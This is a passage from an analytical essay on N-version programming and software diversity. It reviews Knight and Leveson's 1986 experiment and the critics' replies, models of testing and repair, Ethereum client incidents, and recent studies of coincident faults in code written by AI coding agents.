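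Huang and Strigini (2023), in *HEDF*, tried to predict such mistakes before anyone wrote code. Their method starts from error patterns that come from "a cognitive weakness shared by all humans". An analyst searches the requirements for conditions known to trigger these patterns and notes what a programmer is likely to get wrong. One pattern, applying a familiar rule where it no longer holds, describes the cosine mistake well.

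Four analysts used the method on a task from a programming competition with 55 entrants. They forecast 75.7 per cent of the defects the entrants later made, but only 31.8 per cent of the different forms these took. They evidently did best on the mistakes that many people made, which matter most for diverse versions. The analysts predicted much of what went wrong from the requirements and general knowledge of human error, without examining each programmer's education.

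These studies show that people often make the same mistakes, but none compares programmers who had different schooling, so they don't measure how much a common education adds. In *The Links between Human Error Diversity and Software Diversity*, Huang, Liu and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that might help a manager choose programmers who err differently. Personality traits did not predict the diversity of faults, which gives a manager little reason to select programmers by personality test. Cognitive style (a person's habitual way of thinking), along with measurements of the program itself, moderately explained differences in how many faults a program had. Huw (2015), answering Huang on a mailing list, questioned the separation of personality from cognition.

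### The critics' case and the replies

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that the experiment had tested a poor version of their method. Avizienis conjectured that rigorously applying the process developed at UCLA would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms one at a time.

Avizienis and Lyu objected that Knight and Leveson's programmers had each worked alone on a class project, whereas those in UCLA's landing experiment worked in pairs and were paid for a 12-week summer project. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA's programmers were students too, and that they could not see why pay or two extra weeks would make people's errors less alike. They thought professionals' errors might coincide even more often, because students' mistakes and designs are probably more random. Neither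 side had compared students with professionals, so this is also conjecture.

Shape of Code suggests that the use of students explains the high error rate, noting that later studies found fewer errors. But the later experiments in Iowa and Hong Kong also used students, so better specifications and heavier testing are more likely reasons for the drop. A high error rate in individual programs also does not by itself make their failures coincide.

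The critics also thought the task was too small to leave much room for diversity. They compared the experiment's shortest program, of 327 lines, with UCLA's programs, which had at least 1,250. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs averaged 554 lines, and that UCLA's Pascal version had 1,288 lines but only 491 executable statements. Their comparison is fair, but both sets of programs were tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more, so both experiments are evidence only about small modules.

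Joseph complained that no development standards applied and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been sufficient for such software. But they had let the programmers choose their own methods and test their own work before the acceptance test, which served only to exclude unsuitable programs. Their programs' average failure rate of 0.0007 was also lower than any UCLA had published for its own versions.

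The evidence on testing is mixed. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing of eight versions was unlikely to find the faults that made them fail together. They suggest that test writers overlook the same cases as programmers. The NASA experiment partly supports the critics, since *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* judged that proper testing would easily have detected most of the shared faults. Bishop's figures also show that programs from later projects had fewer faults per line. Knight and Leveson's experiment had around 3 faults per 1,000 lines and NASA's had 1, while the Iowa experiment had 0.5 after one acceptance test and 0.05 after a second.

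Two other criticisms were weaker. The 1986 paper describes a required protocol for communication among the programmers, although Avizienis and Lyu wrote that there was none. Knight and Leveson say that the protocol was the same as UCLA's. Some of Knight and Leveson's programmers were also 3,000 miles apart. The comparison of outputs used all 241 results, not just the single yes-or-no launch decision that the critics considered too coarse. When Knight and Leveson's group repeated the vote element by element, the outcome was identical.

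Avizienis objected to calling Knight and Leveson's study an "experiment" because the word implied a repeatable procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published their procedure and specification, and Ron and colleagues have since used that specification to repeat the experiment with AI coding agents.

To settle the dispute, researchers needed to give the same task to teams following UCLA's process and teams following a looser one, then count coincident failures. Nobody had done this at the time, and UCLA had not tested whether its versions failed independently. The later Hong Kong repetition of NASA's task came closest, but it changed too many conditions at once to be decisive. Neither side varied the programmers' education or reference books, so the dispute left open how much shared training contributes to coincident failures.

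### Different faults that fail together

Shared misconceptions only partly explain why versions fail together, because versions with different faults also did so. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced correlated failures to faults in the code. Some came from equivalent logical errors by different programmers, but others came from errors that were apparently different. They concluded that certain special cases among the inputs cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, and they doubted that minor changes to the development environment would do much to reduce such faults.

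Some of these faults were in unrelated parts of the programs, which puzzled Knight and Leveson until they looked at what each program computed for the same input. For example, when three points lie almost on a straight line, one program might lose precision when it compares cosines. Another might calculate the radius of the circle through the points by dividing by the area of their triangle, which is close to zero. The same three points therefore expose different mistakes in different procedures.

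Plots of the failing inputs support this account. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Paul Ammann that varied two coordinates of an input to the same programs and held the others fixed. At the resolution they used, the inputs on which a program failed formed solid regions rather than scattered points. The regions varied widely in size. One appeared on a grid with steps of 0.2, while another required steps of one millionth, and a test whose values are only close to such a small region will miss it. Two versions fail together wherever their regions overlap, even if different faults produced them.

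Ammann and Knight used this finding to propose a different defence, called data diversity. The system moves each radar point slightly, within the radar's accuracy, and runs the program again. In their trials, larger movements were more likely to take the input out of the failure region. The method needs only one program, but it suits only tasks in which small changes to the input are harmless.

Versions can also fail on the same inputs because of error masking, which Bishop describes in the PODS programs. The Launch Interceptor task has many opportunities for masking. With 100 points there are 98 groups of three consecutive points, and a single large enough triangle meets the area condition. Two unrelated faults that each produce a false "yes" therefore show only when all 98 triangles are too small.

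Comparing the 15 conditions separately does not remove the effect, because the masking happens inside each condition. Masking can occur wherever a program reduces many values to fewer, for instance by taking the largest of several readings or choosing between two branches.

Bishop and F. D. Pullen calculated that masking could produce dependency factors of between ten and a hundred in the Launch Interceptor task. Over all pairs of versions, the observed number of joint failures was about 36 times what independence predicts, so masking might account for much of that average. Bishop therefore suggests that the task could be something of a worst case for masking. Masking cannot fully explain dependent failures in other tasks. NASA's sensor task and the landing task mostly involve arithmetic, which leaves little room for masking, yet dependent failures still limited the benefit of voting in both.

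### What an assessor can ask

An assessor can begin by asking where the developers studied, what they have worked on, and whether they have worked together. The answers mainly establish nominal diversity, which on its own is weak evidence that the versions will fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by people from separate universities, with very different amounts of experience, still failed together.

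Finding out what the programmers believe about the task is more useful. Before coding starts, the assessor can ask each team separately which inputs it expects to be difficult and how its program will treat a few awkward ones, such as three points on a line or two equal readings. If two teams give the same wrong answer, the assessor has found a shared misconception while it is still easy to correct. Huang and Strigini's method is one way to choose the awkward cases, and a specialist can add others. The assessor should also check that each team has the specialist knowledge the task requires. Someone who understood numerical analysis would probably have noticed the cosine mistake, whereas another general programmer from a different university might have repeated it.

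Each team should record where it found every important formula or algorithm, whether in a textbook or other reference, in code from a website, or in advice from a colleague. If two versions rely on the same source, the assessor should treat it as a common dependency and have somebody derive the formula from scratch, paying attention to its limiting cases. Different books may give the same incomplete rule, so the assessor should also compare the formulas themselves. Assigning different books to different teams seems sensible, but none of these experiments measured how much it helps.

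An assessor should also ask who wrote the reference program that supplies the expected answers, and what they wrote it from. Knight and Leveson accepted that a fault might be common to all 27 versions and the gold program, though they thought it very unlikely. An undetected common fault would only have strengthened their conclusion, but it matters a great deal to an assessor who wants to know how often a system will fail.

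*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes an extreme case in a program that processes a catalogue of satellites. Two supposedly independent checking procedures imported the same set of constants, so no input could make them disagree about a satellite's status code. The errors were found only when someone checked the original source's description of its data. An assessor should therefore trace every constant, table and sample answer that the versions share with each other or with the reference program. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, all the versions shared even the value of π, and a wrong digit could have affected any of them.

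The fault records should include the cause of each mistake. If a programmer typed the wrong index, another team is unlikely to have made the same slip in the same place. If the programmer misunderstood the geometry, the assessor should test every other version, even those whose code looks completely different, on the inputs that expose the misunderstanding and on the special cases near them.

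## Keeping versions apart through clarifications, tests and fixes

Versions that start with different designs, tools and programmers can grow more alike every time somebody works on them. For example, three teams may each write a version of the program that shuts a plant down at 150 bar. In the first month, one team asks whether a reading of exactly 150 counts as too high, and the coordinator replies to all three. Before delivery, all three versions take the same acceptance test. When they disagree in a trial, the team in the minority changes its code to match the other two. Three years later, an engineer fixes a fault in one version and copies the fix into the others. By the tenth year, most of the original programmers have left, and one group maintains all three versions.

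Most of these steps make each version better, which is why projects take them. An assessor has to find out whether they also made the versions more likely to fail together and, if so, whether the improvement outweighed that added risk.

### Answering one team or all of them

Correcting the specification removes a likely cause of faults from several versions at once. But if the correction came from one team's question, it may also pass that team's view of the problem to the others. Salako and Strigini point out that the system's reliability depends both on how often one version fails and on how often the second fails when the first has. A correction can make the first version fail less often while making the second more likely to fail when the first does.

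Suppose a passage is so unclear that each of two isolated teams has a 30 per cent chance of handling a certain input wrongly. Both get it wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The coordinator could instead send both teams a reply. Nineteen times in twenty the reply is right, and each team then has only a 1 per cent chance of error. One time in twenty it is wrong, and both teams follow it. The chance that both versions fail on the input is now

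0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 = 0.0501

If one version fails, the other now has an 84 per cent chance of failing too, up from 30 per cent. But the two fail together only a little more than half as often as before, so complete isolation would have been worse.

The answer changes if the passage is slightly clearer. If each isolated team would go wrong only 20 per cent of the time, both would do so with probability 0.04. A single reply to both teams then makes a joint error more likely, even though it cuts each version's chance of error from 20 per cent to 6. Separate replies from two coordinators would do better than either policy, with a joint probability of 0.0035, if the coordinators' mistakes were independent.

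Boeing argued against separate teams for the 777 because isolation would hinder useful communication with system engineers. Salako and Strigini object that the choice is not all or nothing, since diverse teams that communicate a little might do better than either fully isolated teams or a single version. They have no theorem for communication that the teams themselves initiate. Its effect depends on how often it removes errors and how often it spreads them, and a project seldom knows either figure.

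In Avizienis's procedure, the coordinator can choose who receives each reply. A reasonable rule is to send every team any statement of what the plant needs, such as "shut down at 150 bar and above", but to send advice on method, such as how to smooth the readings, only to the team that asked. The coordinator should also reword a question before sending it out with the answer, since the original wording may reveal how the team that asked is solving the problem.

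Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, suggest treating a clarification sent to all teams as a common test that affects only a few inputs. A correct clarification fixes every version on those inputs, and a wrong one makes every version fail on them. An assessor can therefore use the coordinator's log of clarifications to choose inputs to test on every version, and check the results against expected answers worked out independently of the clarifications.

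### How testing changes the common-fault proportion

Testing removes faults from every version, but it may remove shared and unshared faults at different rates. Bishop extended his fault model to predict the effect on the common-fault proportion, β. A team makes mistake *i* with probability *s*(*i*), as before, and the mistake now has a probability *t*(*i*) of surviving that team's testing. For versions A and B, the proportion after testing is

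β′ = Σ *s*(*i*)² *t*A(*i*) *t*B(*i*) ÷ Σ *s*(*i*) *t*A(*i*)

Suppose there are 100 possible mistakes and a team has a 10 per cent chance of making each one. An average version then has ten faults and shares one of them with the other version, so β is 0.1. If testing removes nine tenths of the faults from each version, the fraction left, *f*, is 0.1.

If both teams use the same test set, the tests may expose the same 90 mistakes in both versions and miss the same ten. Each version then keeps one fault on average. The expected number of shared faults is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so β is still 0.1.

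If instead each team finds faults at random, a fault has a one in ten chance of surviving in each version, and a shared fault has a one in a hundred chance of surviving in both. Each version again keeps one fault on average, but the expected number of shared faults is 0.01, so β falls to *f* × β = 0.01. The same happens if one team finds faults in a fixed order and the other finds them at random.

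The improvement from a second version levels off at 1/β. This limit stays at 10 with the common test set and rises to 100 with random removal. If each tested version has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, the pair fails about 101 times in a million demands with the common test set and 11 times with random removal.

Both results assume that how easily a test finds a mistake is unrelated to how many programmers make it. Suppose there are 50 rare mistakes, which each team makes 2 per cent of the time, and five common ones, which each team makes 20 per cent of the time. β starts at 0.11. A shared test set that exposes all the rare mistakes and none of the common ones raises β to 0.2, which roughly halves the ceiling, to 5. A test set that exposes only the common mistakes lowers β to 0.02. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests tend to make the same common mistakes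 as programmers, which would make the first case plausible, but they knew of no data on how testing affects shared faults.

Bishop keeps the assumptions of his original fault model, including that the two teams make their mistakes independently, and also assumes that their testing is equally effective. The model does not account for repairs that introduce new faults.

Some data support these assumptions. If Knight and Leveson's programmers picked their 45 faults independently, about five of the 27 programs should have been free of faults, and six were. This is one count from one experiment, so the agreement could be luck. In the programming-contest data, faults that affected more inputs were not noticeably more or less common, except among the faults that affected the largest share of inputs. Tests find a fault sooner if it affects more inputs, so the order in which faults were removed from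 those programs should have had little to do with how common they were.

The Karlsruhe reactor-trip experiment is evidence against applying this everywhere. Faults from the specification made up 12 of the 104 faults overall, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. An assessor should therefore allow for β to rise during common testing.

The gain from separate testing is also easy to overstate, because some faults are hard for any tester to find. In the example with 100 mistakes, suppose five escape every test either team thinks of, and each of the other 95 survives testing about one time in 19. Testing still removes nine tenths of the faults, but β falls only to 0.053, and the ceiling is 19 instead of 100. Two test sets help most if their writers look for different things. For example, one team might generate random plant histories while the other works through the boundary values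 of every condition.

### Two short test sets or one long one

Popov and Littlewood reach a similar conclusion by following inputs instead of faults. They first assume that testers recognise every failure and that every repair works. Let ξ(*x*, *t*) be the chance that a randomly drawn version still fails on input *x* after testing with set *t*. If two versions come from the same development process and go through separately chosen test sets, they both fail on *x* with a probability equal to the square of ξ's average over all the sets. If they go through the same set, the probability is

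(average of ξ)² + variance of ξ between test sets

In an extreme case, suppose half of the possible test sets remove the failure on *x* from every version, and the other half leave every version failing. One tested version fails on *x* half the time. Two versions with separate test sets fail together a quarter of the time, but two versions with the same set fail together half the time. The variance here is 0.25, the largest possible.

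If the two development processes differ, a covariance replaces the variance. The covariance could in principle be negative, and the common test set would then be the better choice. Popov and Littlewood do not know what conditions would make it negative and doubt that this is realistic.

These comparisons give each version the same amount of testing. A manager with two test sets could also run both sets on both versions. Under the same assumptions this cannot do harm, because each version loses every fault that its own set would have removed and perhaps some others. This makes sense if tests take a lot of work to write but little to run. If tests are easy to write but each one needs a day on a plant simulator, giving each version its own set makes better use of the simulator. Popov and Littlewood think writing and running tests both usually take a lot of work, and their model does not determine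 which option is better in that case.

### Comparing versions during testing

In back-to-back testing, engineers run the versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, so they do not have to work out the right answer to every test in advance.

Bishop reports that back-to-back testing found 31 of 33 distinct faults in a re-run of PODS, the reactor-protection experiment. The experimenters found the other two by comparing the final programs from the re-run with the supposedly perfect programs from the original project. One was a small numerical error within the permitted tolerance, and the other may not have been a fault.

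The same comparison revealed a fault common to the "perfect" programs, which an incorrect acceptance test in the original project had left in them. Comparing programs that share a fault may never expose it, because they can all produce the same wrong result. The experimenters found this one only when they brought in programs with a different history.

Back-to-back testing was less successful in two other experiments, finding 18 of 27 faults in the Launch Interceptor programs and 123 of 270 in another set, although it did as well there as the alternative methods. Bishop thinks the procedure may explain part of the difference. In the PODS re-run, the experimenters analysed all three programs whenever any disagreed, and they retested after each repair, which exposed faults that earlier ones had hidden. The other two experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority vote correctly identified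 the faulty program, so they did not record faults when two wrong programs outvoted a correct one.

A project that settles disagreements by majority makes the same error with worse consequences, because it then changes the correct program. If the teams in the original PODS experiment had adopted the majority's answer, they would have repaired the five faults that were each in only one version. Two other faults were each in two of the three versions. If the faulty programs gave matching outputs, the teams would have put the fault into the only version without it, and no later comparison could have revealed it. When versions disagree, somebody should check all of them against the plant's needs and change only those that are wrong.

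Popov and Littlewood work out the worst case for back-to-back testing, in which all the versions give the same wrong answer whenever they all fail on an input. The engineers see no disagreement on those inputs, so they repair only the faults that make one version fail alone. Each version becomes more reliable, but a pair in which either version can act alone gains nothing, because it fails only on inputs where both versions fail. With enough testing, the two versions would fail on exactly the same inputs, and the pair would be no more reliable than either of them. At the other extreme, if versions that fail together never give matching answers, comparing them works as well as having a perfect list of expected results.

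In a shutdown system with a yes-or-no output, any two wrong answers match, so versions that fail on the same input make the same wrong final decision. Comparing intermediate results too, such as the smoothed pressure, gives the versions more chances to disagree, but it requires every version to calculate those results, which restricts their designs. A project can reduce this restriction by comparing only intermediate values that two versions already happen to calculate.

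### Restoring a failed version from the others

Designers of a system that runs for hours or months may want to bring a failed version back into service. In community error recovery, a scheme Avizienis describes, the specification sets recovery points at which every version passes its internal data to the supervising program. The program works out a consensus and overwrites the failed version's data with it.

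This works only if the versions store the same things. Suppose version A keeps the last five pressure readings, while version B keeps one smoothed value and a count of consecutive high readings. The supervising program cannot rebuild B's count from A's data unless somebody has written a translation between them. If it restores only the smoothed value, B restarts with a mixture of good and bad data and may fail again immediately. Knight and Leveson conclude that this kind of recovery requires identical internal states, and the UCLA researchers concluded from their experiment that teams should add no stored variables of their own. The restriction lasts as long as the system does, so a maintenance team that needs one more stored value has to add it to every version, along with the idea behind it.

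Avizienis acknowledges that the recovery goes wrong if most of the versions hold the same erroneous data. If two of three versions hold the same wrong value for the pressure, recovery will overwrite the correct value in the third. Without recovery, the third version's output would continue to differ from the others, and an operator might notice.

Other designs avoid copying data between versions. Bishop describes the Airbus flight controls, which pair two diverse computers so that one monitors the other. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. Many control programs can also recover by themselves, because fresh sensor readings gradually replace their stored data. A restarted version of the pressure program would need only five new readings to compute its average again. For such programs, letting the failed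 version rebuild its own data is usually better than making all the versions alike so that they can share it.

### One repair or three

When a fault turns up in all three versions, the quickest remedy is to write one repair and copy it. Suppose that any repair has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. With the copied repair, all three versions are wrong together 5 per cent of the time. If three people write separate repairs and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

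3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 per cent. For a pair in which either version can act alone, the two figures are 5 per cent and 0.25 per cent.

The three repairs will probably not be independent, because their authors work from the same description of what to change. If that description is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and each author's own mistakes raise the chance of a wrong repair to 5 per cent, a majority of the three will be wrong 2.3 per cent of the time. This is less than half the rate for a copied repair, but more than three times the rate for independent repairs.

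Separate repairs also take longer, and the system keeps running with the known fault while the teams work. We assume that the copied repair takes one week and the separate repairs take seven. We also assume that a wrong repair leaves the old fault as it was, and that an inspection two years after the fault's discovery corrects any mistake. We compare the policies by the average number of days on which the system would still respond wrongly if the triggering input arrived.

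| Policy | Calculation | Exposed days in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one repair after a week | 7 + 0.05 × 723 | 43 |
| Install three separate repairs after seven weeks | 49 + 0.00725 × 681 | 54 |
| Copy one repair after a week, then replace it with three separate ones after seven | 7 + 0.05 × 42 + 0.00725 × 681 | 14 |

In this case, copying the repair is better than waiting for separate ones. Separate repairs would be worth the wait only if they took at most about 31 days longer than the copied one. If a wrong repair could stay hidden for ten years, that limit would rise to about 157 days. As a rough rule for these error rates, the acceptable extra wait is 4.3 per cent of the time a mistake would remain undiscovered. Waiting is less risky if the plant can run at a lower pressure in the meantime.

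The combined policy does best, provided that the people writing the later repairs do not see the first one. It also means changing every version twice, and the table leaves out the chance that a repair introduces a new fault worse than the old one. Popov and Littlewood also found imperfect repairs hard to model. They could only set limits on the result, and to do so they had to assume that repairs never add new faults.

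The choice is easier when fewer versions contain the fault. If only one of three has it, the other two normally outvote it, so its team has time to repair it properly. Copying the repair into the other two would not help and could give all three the same new mistake. If two versions have the fault, one correct repair restores a correct majority. Two separate repairs both fail only 0.25 per cent of the time, whereas a copied repair fails 5 per cent of the time.

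All of this depends on different people writing the repairs for each version. Littlewood and Strigini consider simple separation between teams the most important measure for diversity, partly because human error is to some extent random, so people working apart on the same task may make different mistakes. A project loses that protection when it merges its maintenance teams, because an engineer who misreads a new requirement can then repeat the mistake in every version.

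The advantage of merging is that someone who has just found a fault in one program knows to look for it in the others. Separate teams can get much of this benefit by exchanging the failing input and the correct response, without any code or explanation. A manager who sees all the repairs can also tell the second team to avoid the first team's method. Salako and Strigini suggest that a manager similarly adjust one team's process during development to keep it as different as possible from the other's.

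If one group already maintains all the versions, the assessor should treat each change since that group took over as a common dependency. The claim of diversity then covers only the code that the separate teams wrote.

### Evidence from systems in service

Nearly all the figures above come from models and small experiments. Salako and Strigini describe the experimental evidence as limited and hard to generalise, especially to highly reliable systems. Littlewood and Strigini say better statistics are unlikely because there are too many combinations of practices to test, and a practice that worked in one project might not work in the next. Bishop's review describes how railway, Airbus and Canadian reactor systems use diverse software, but gives no history of how their versions changed during maintenance. An assessor of such a system will have to rely mainly on the operator's change records.

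The public records of Ethereum's client programs offer a little evidence. In the Holesky failure of February 2025, three clients accepted an invalid block because each had a wrong contract address in its settings. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some had defaulted to a string of zeros, and others used the address for the main network. Either value made a client overlook deposits at the real address. Comparing the settings would have revealed the difference, even though all three clients accepted the block.

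EtherWorld's *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report* records a fix in each of the three clients. Each team only had to enter one public value, so these fixes are not a useful test of separate repairs.

The case is more informative about recovery. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that developers found the cause within an hour and patches followed quickly, but by then a large majority of the network had voted for the invalid block. While catching up with the network, a node running Lighthouse, Sigma Prime's own program, follows the chain with the most votes without verifying the transactions in each block. Once a checkpoint has enough votes, the node ignores any block that does not descend from that checkpoint. Lighthouse nodes therefore became stuck on the wrong chain, although Lighthouse did not contain the original fault. As in community error recovery, the majority's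 bad data displaced good data.

Correcting the address could not undo this. The developers had to add an option that let operators name the bad block and reject everything built on it, and another that let them choose a trusted node to copy from. Meanwhile, the storage a Lighthouse node needed grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte. A plan for repairing diverse versions should also cover how to remove the wrong data the fault has already spread.

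A later upgrade, which reached Ethereum's main network on 3 December 2025, has a longer record. The *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists 39 important problems and repairs in 11 clients, each in that client's own code repository. Most look specific to one program, such as a crash in one client or a slow calculation in another. In one entry, a client's check of a cryptographic proof disagreed with the other clients' checks, so comparing versions was still exposing faults. But Geth and Nethermind both had trouble with the version number attached to a new kind of data, and Lighthouse and Erigon both had trouble when the new rules took effect.

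The titles of these entries do not show whether the teams made equivalent mistakes or whether one team borrowed another's fix. Separate repositories alone do not make the clients diverse. To learn more, an assessor would have to compare the code changes and test all the other clients with the input that exposed each fault.

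## Checking versions written by AI coding agents

Cost has mostly limited N-version programming to railways, aircraft and reactors, because three versions take roughly three times as much programming as one. AI coding agents remove much of that cost. An agent combines a large language model, trained on text and code, with software called a harness, which lets the model read files, run commands and test its own work. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, used two agents to produce 34 chess engines in 17 languages. A typical engine in a mainstream language cost an estimated $2 to $30. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes working alone to build five ports of a drawing application in about 120 evening hours, and calls the method a revival of N-version programming.

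With agents, a manager can choose a different model, harness or programming language for each version instead of hiring separate teams. The versions are easy to isolate, since two sessions share nothing unless somebody connects them. But these choices make the versions diverse only in name. Different companies' models learned from much of the same public code, and Martyn (2026) warns in *N-version programming moves the goal posts* that they may share weaknesses, as people taught alike do. The versions also still depend on the same specification. Hickey's ports all follow one 23,000-line document, and each contains between zero and about 95,000 lines of separately written code.

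### The 1986 experiment repeated with agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, published by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in June 2026, repeats Knight and Leveson's experiment. They used five harnesses and 23 models, and had each model write the missile-launch program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. They gave every agent the original specification word for word, the 15 worked examples and the function for comparing real numbers, and suggested no algorithms in the prompts.

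Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random acceptance cases. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. The agents had no chance to repair rejected programs, according to Shape of Code.

Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program. Individually, the versions were good. Twenty-seven never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. The average version failed 387 times, compared with 702 for the students' programs in 1986.

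Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently. That ratio understates the dependence, because the 1986 statistic counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or eighteen. The worst program also inflates the expected figure, since it is involved in about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Counting every pair of versions that failed on each input gives about 64,000 joint failures against 116 expected, a factor of roughly 550. The same calculation gave a factor of about 36 for the students' versions.

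The 21 versions that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Of these 121 pairs, 81 were written in different languages and 87 used different harnesses. The published counts imply that 16 versions (eight in Rust, four in Pascal and four in Python) failed on an identical set of 419 inputs. Two more versions failed on those 419 inputs and on others. Another pair shared a set of ten failing inputs, which brings the total to 429.

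### The wrong circle and the ambiguous angle

The main fault the programs shared was in how they checked two of the 15 launch conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. This requires finding the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three.

The smallest circle containing three points is the same as the circle through all three if every angle of their triangle is less than 90 degrees. If one angle is more than 90 degrees, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the third point lies inside it. For example, a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 8.5. If the radius limit is 5, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

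Random testing seldom exposes this mistake. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random cases. Error masking probably contributes, because in the first of the two conditions, any other group of points that really is too spread out hides the mistake. A test containing only the three points above, spaced as the condition requires, has no other group that could hide it.

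A smaller fault comes from the specification, which leaves open whether a program should measure the angle at a point as the interior angle, which is at most 180 degrees, or as a full turn minus that angle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers to about six digits. For example, interior angles of 3.141586 and 3.141594 radians both round to 3.14159. When each is subtracted from a full turn, the results round to 3.14160 and 3.14159, so a program that measures angles this way finds a difference. Versions written with one Gemini model disagreed with the reference program for this reason, and they are probably the pair that failed together on ten inputs.

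In their list of contributions, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their own fault analysis does not support this. In that analysis, they class the circle mistake, which accounts for 419 of the 429 coincident failures, as an implementation error. Adding a sentence to the specification would settle which angle to use, but the circle condition already has only one meaning, so the project needs a check on the geometry to catch that mistake.

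### What voting still gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and took a majority vote in each. The average group failed 131 times, about a third as often as the average single version, and 68 per cent of the groups never failed. The worst group failed 419 times.

That maximum comes from the circle fault, which eighteen versions contain. The 5,406 groups (31 per cent) with at least two of these versions fail on all 419 inputs. Another 46 groups contain both members of the smaller pair and fail ten times. The rest never fail, so voting prevented failures from faults in only one member of a group, but not from faults shared by two.

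Much of the threefold gain comes from outvoting one very bad program. Without the worst version, the average single version fails 173 times and the average group of three fails 123 times. The students' programs were individually worse, but voting reduced their failures about 19-fold.

Requiring three different languages would not have helped. Among the groups with one version in each language, 32 per cent fail on the 419 inputs, about the same as among all groups. Larger groups fail less often, 27 per cent of the time with five versions and 19 per cent with nine, because most versions (30 of the 48) handle the circle correctly. Agents write code cheaply enough to make these larger votes affordable.

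The results come from one specification. It is decades old and public, so the models' training data may include it and later discussions of its faults. Each configuration ran once, so nobody knows how often the same agent would repeat the circle mistake. Each harness also ran its own set of models, so the effect of the harness cannot be separated from that of the model. The models date from before mid-2026, and newer ones may well avoid this mistake. That would make each version more reliable, but it would not show that the remaining failures are independent.

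### Varying the model, the language or the prompt

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader experiment that gives a better idea of which differences matter. The experiment used twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles on 224 contest problems. The paper calculates how much a majority vote would improve reliability if the versions failed independently, then measures what share of that gain the vote achieved. The table gives the results for groups of three versions.

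| What varies | Share of the gain if all three are the same | Share if at least two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models helped most but achieved less than half of the possible gain, and five versions did little better than three. Explicitly asking for an unconventional solution made little difference. The most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, while the stronger of the two scored 0.98 alone. A project should therefore measure its best single model before using a vote.

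Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were arranged. Voting can still help when a shared fault causes programs to fail on different inputs. But varied failures in a test are a poor guide to what will happen on other inputs, where the same fault may make all the programs fail at once.

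Programming language mattered much more in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 14 models wrote programs for three problems from the contest archive that van der Meulen had used, and the programs were paired so that either version could act alone. On the number-sequence problem, with an average probability of failure on demand of 1 in 20,000, pairing an AI-written C++ program with a Java one improved reliability about 44,000-fold. A random AI-written pair gained about 4,800-fold, whereas independent failures would have given a 20,000-fold gain.

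These ratios are fragile because almost all the programs in such reliable pools are perfect, so a handful of faulty ones determine the result. The kind of fault probably matters too. Changing the language can prevent a number from overflowing its storage, as can happen in C, but it does not correct a mistaken idea about circles. Adding a second language when already using a second model takes little effort, but it is a poor substitute for the second model.

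The most promising pairing for an AI-written version may be with a human-written one. On a problem about dividing factorials, at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 100,000, mixed pairs improved reliability 407-fold, compared with 212-fold for pairs of human-written programs and 119-fold for pairs of AI-written programs.

Results on the number-sequence problem suggest why. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, human programs failed about 43 per cent of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5 per cent. In the ranges that Almeida and colleagues tested, the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 cases, so these failures reflect the oversight van der Meulen had found. Programs from smaller models with downloadable weights failed on these cases much as human programs did. The commercial models may have done better simply because their training data covered this well-known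 mistake. On the third problem, however, AI-written programs did badly on nearly every test that human programs mostly passed, perhaps because the models got the required output format wrong.

The human programs in this study predate AI assistants. A programmer who now writes the "human" version with an assistant's help brings back some of the dependence.

### Packages that several models choose

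Agents also choose which libraries a program uses, and their choices can converge. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 Python tasks and asked them to state a release number for every library. The requests library, which fetches web pages, has more than 50 releases, but 75 per cent of the answers for it named release 2.31.0. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 per cent of tasks included at least one release with a known security flaw. The five most common flawed releases each appeared in the output of at least nine of the ten models. Telling the models to choose safe releases did not meaningfully help, but giving them approved release numbers reduced the problem substantially.

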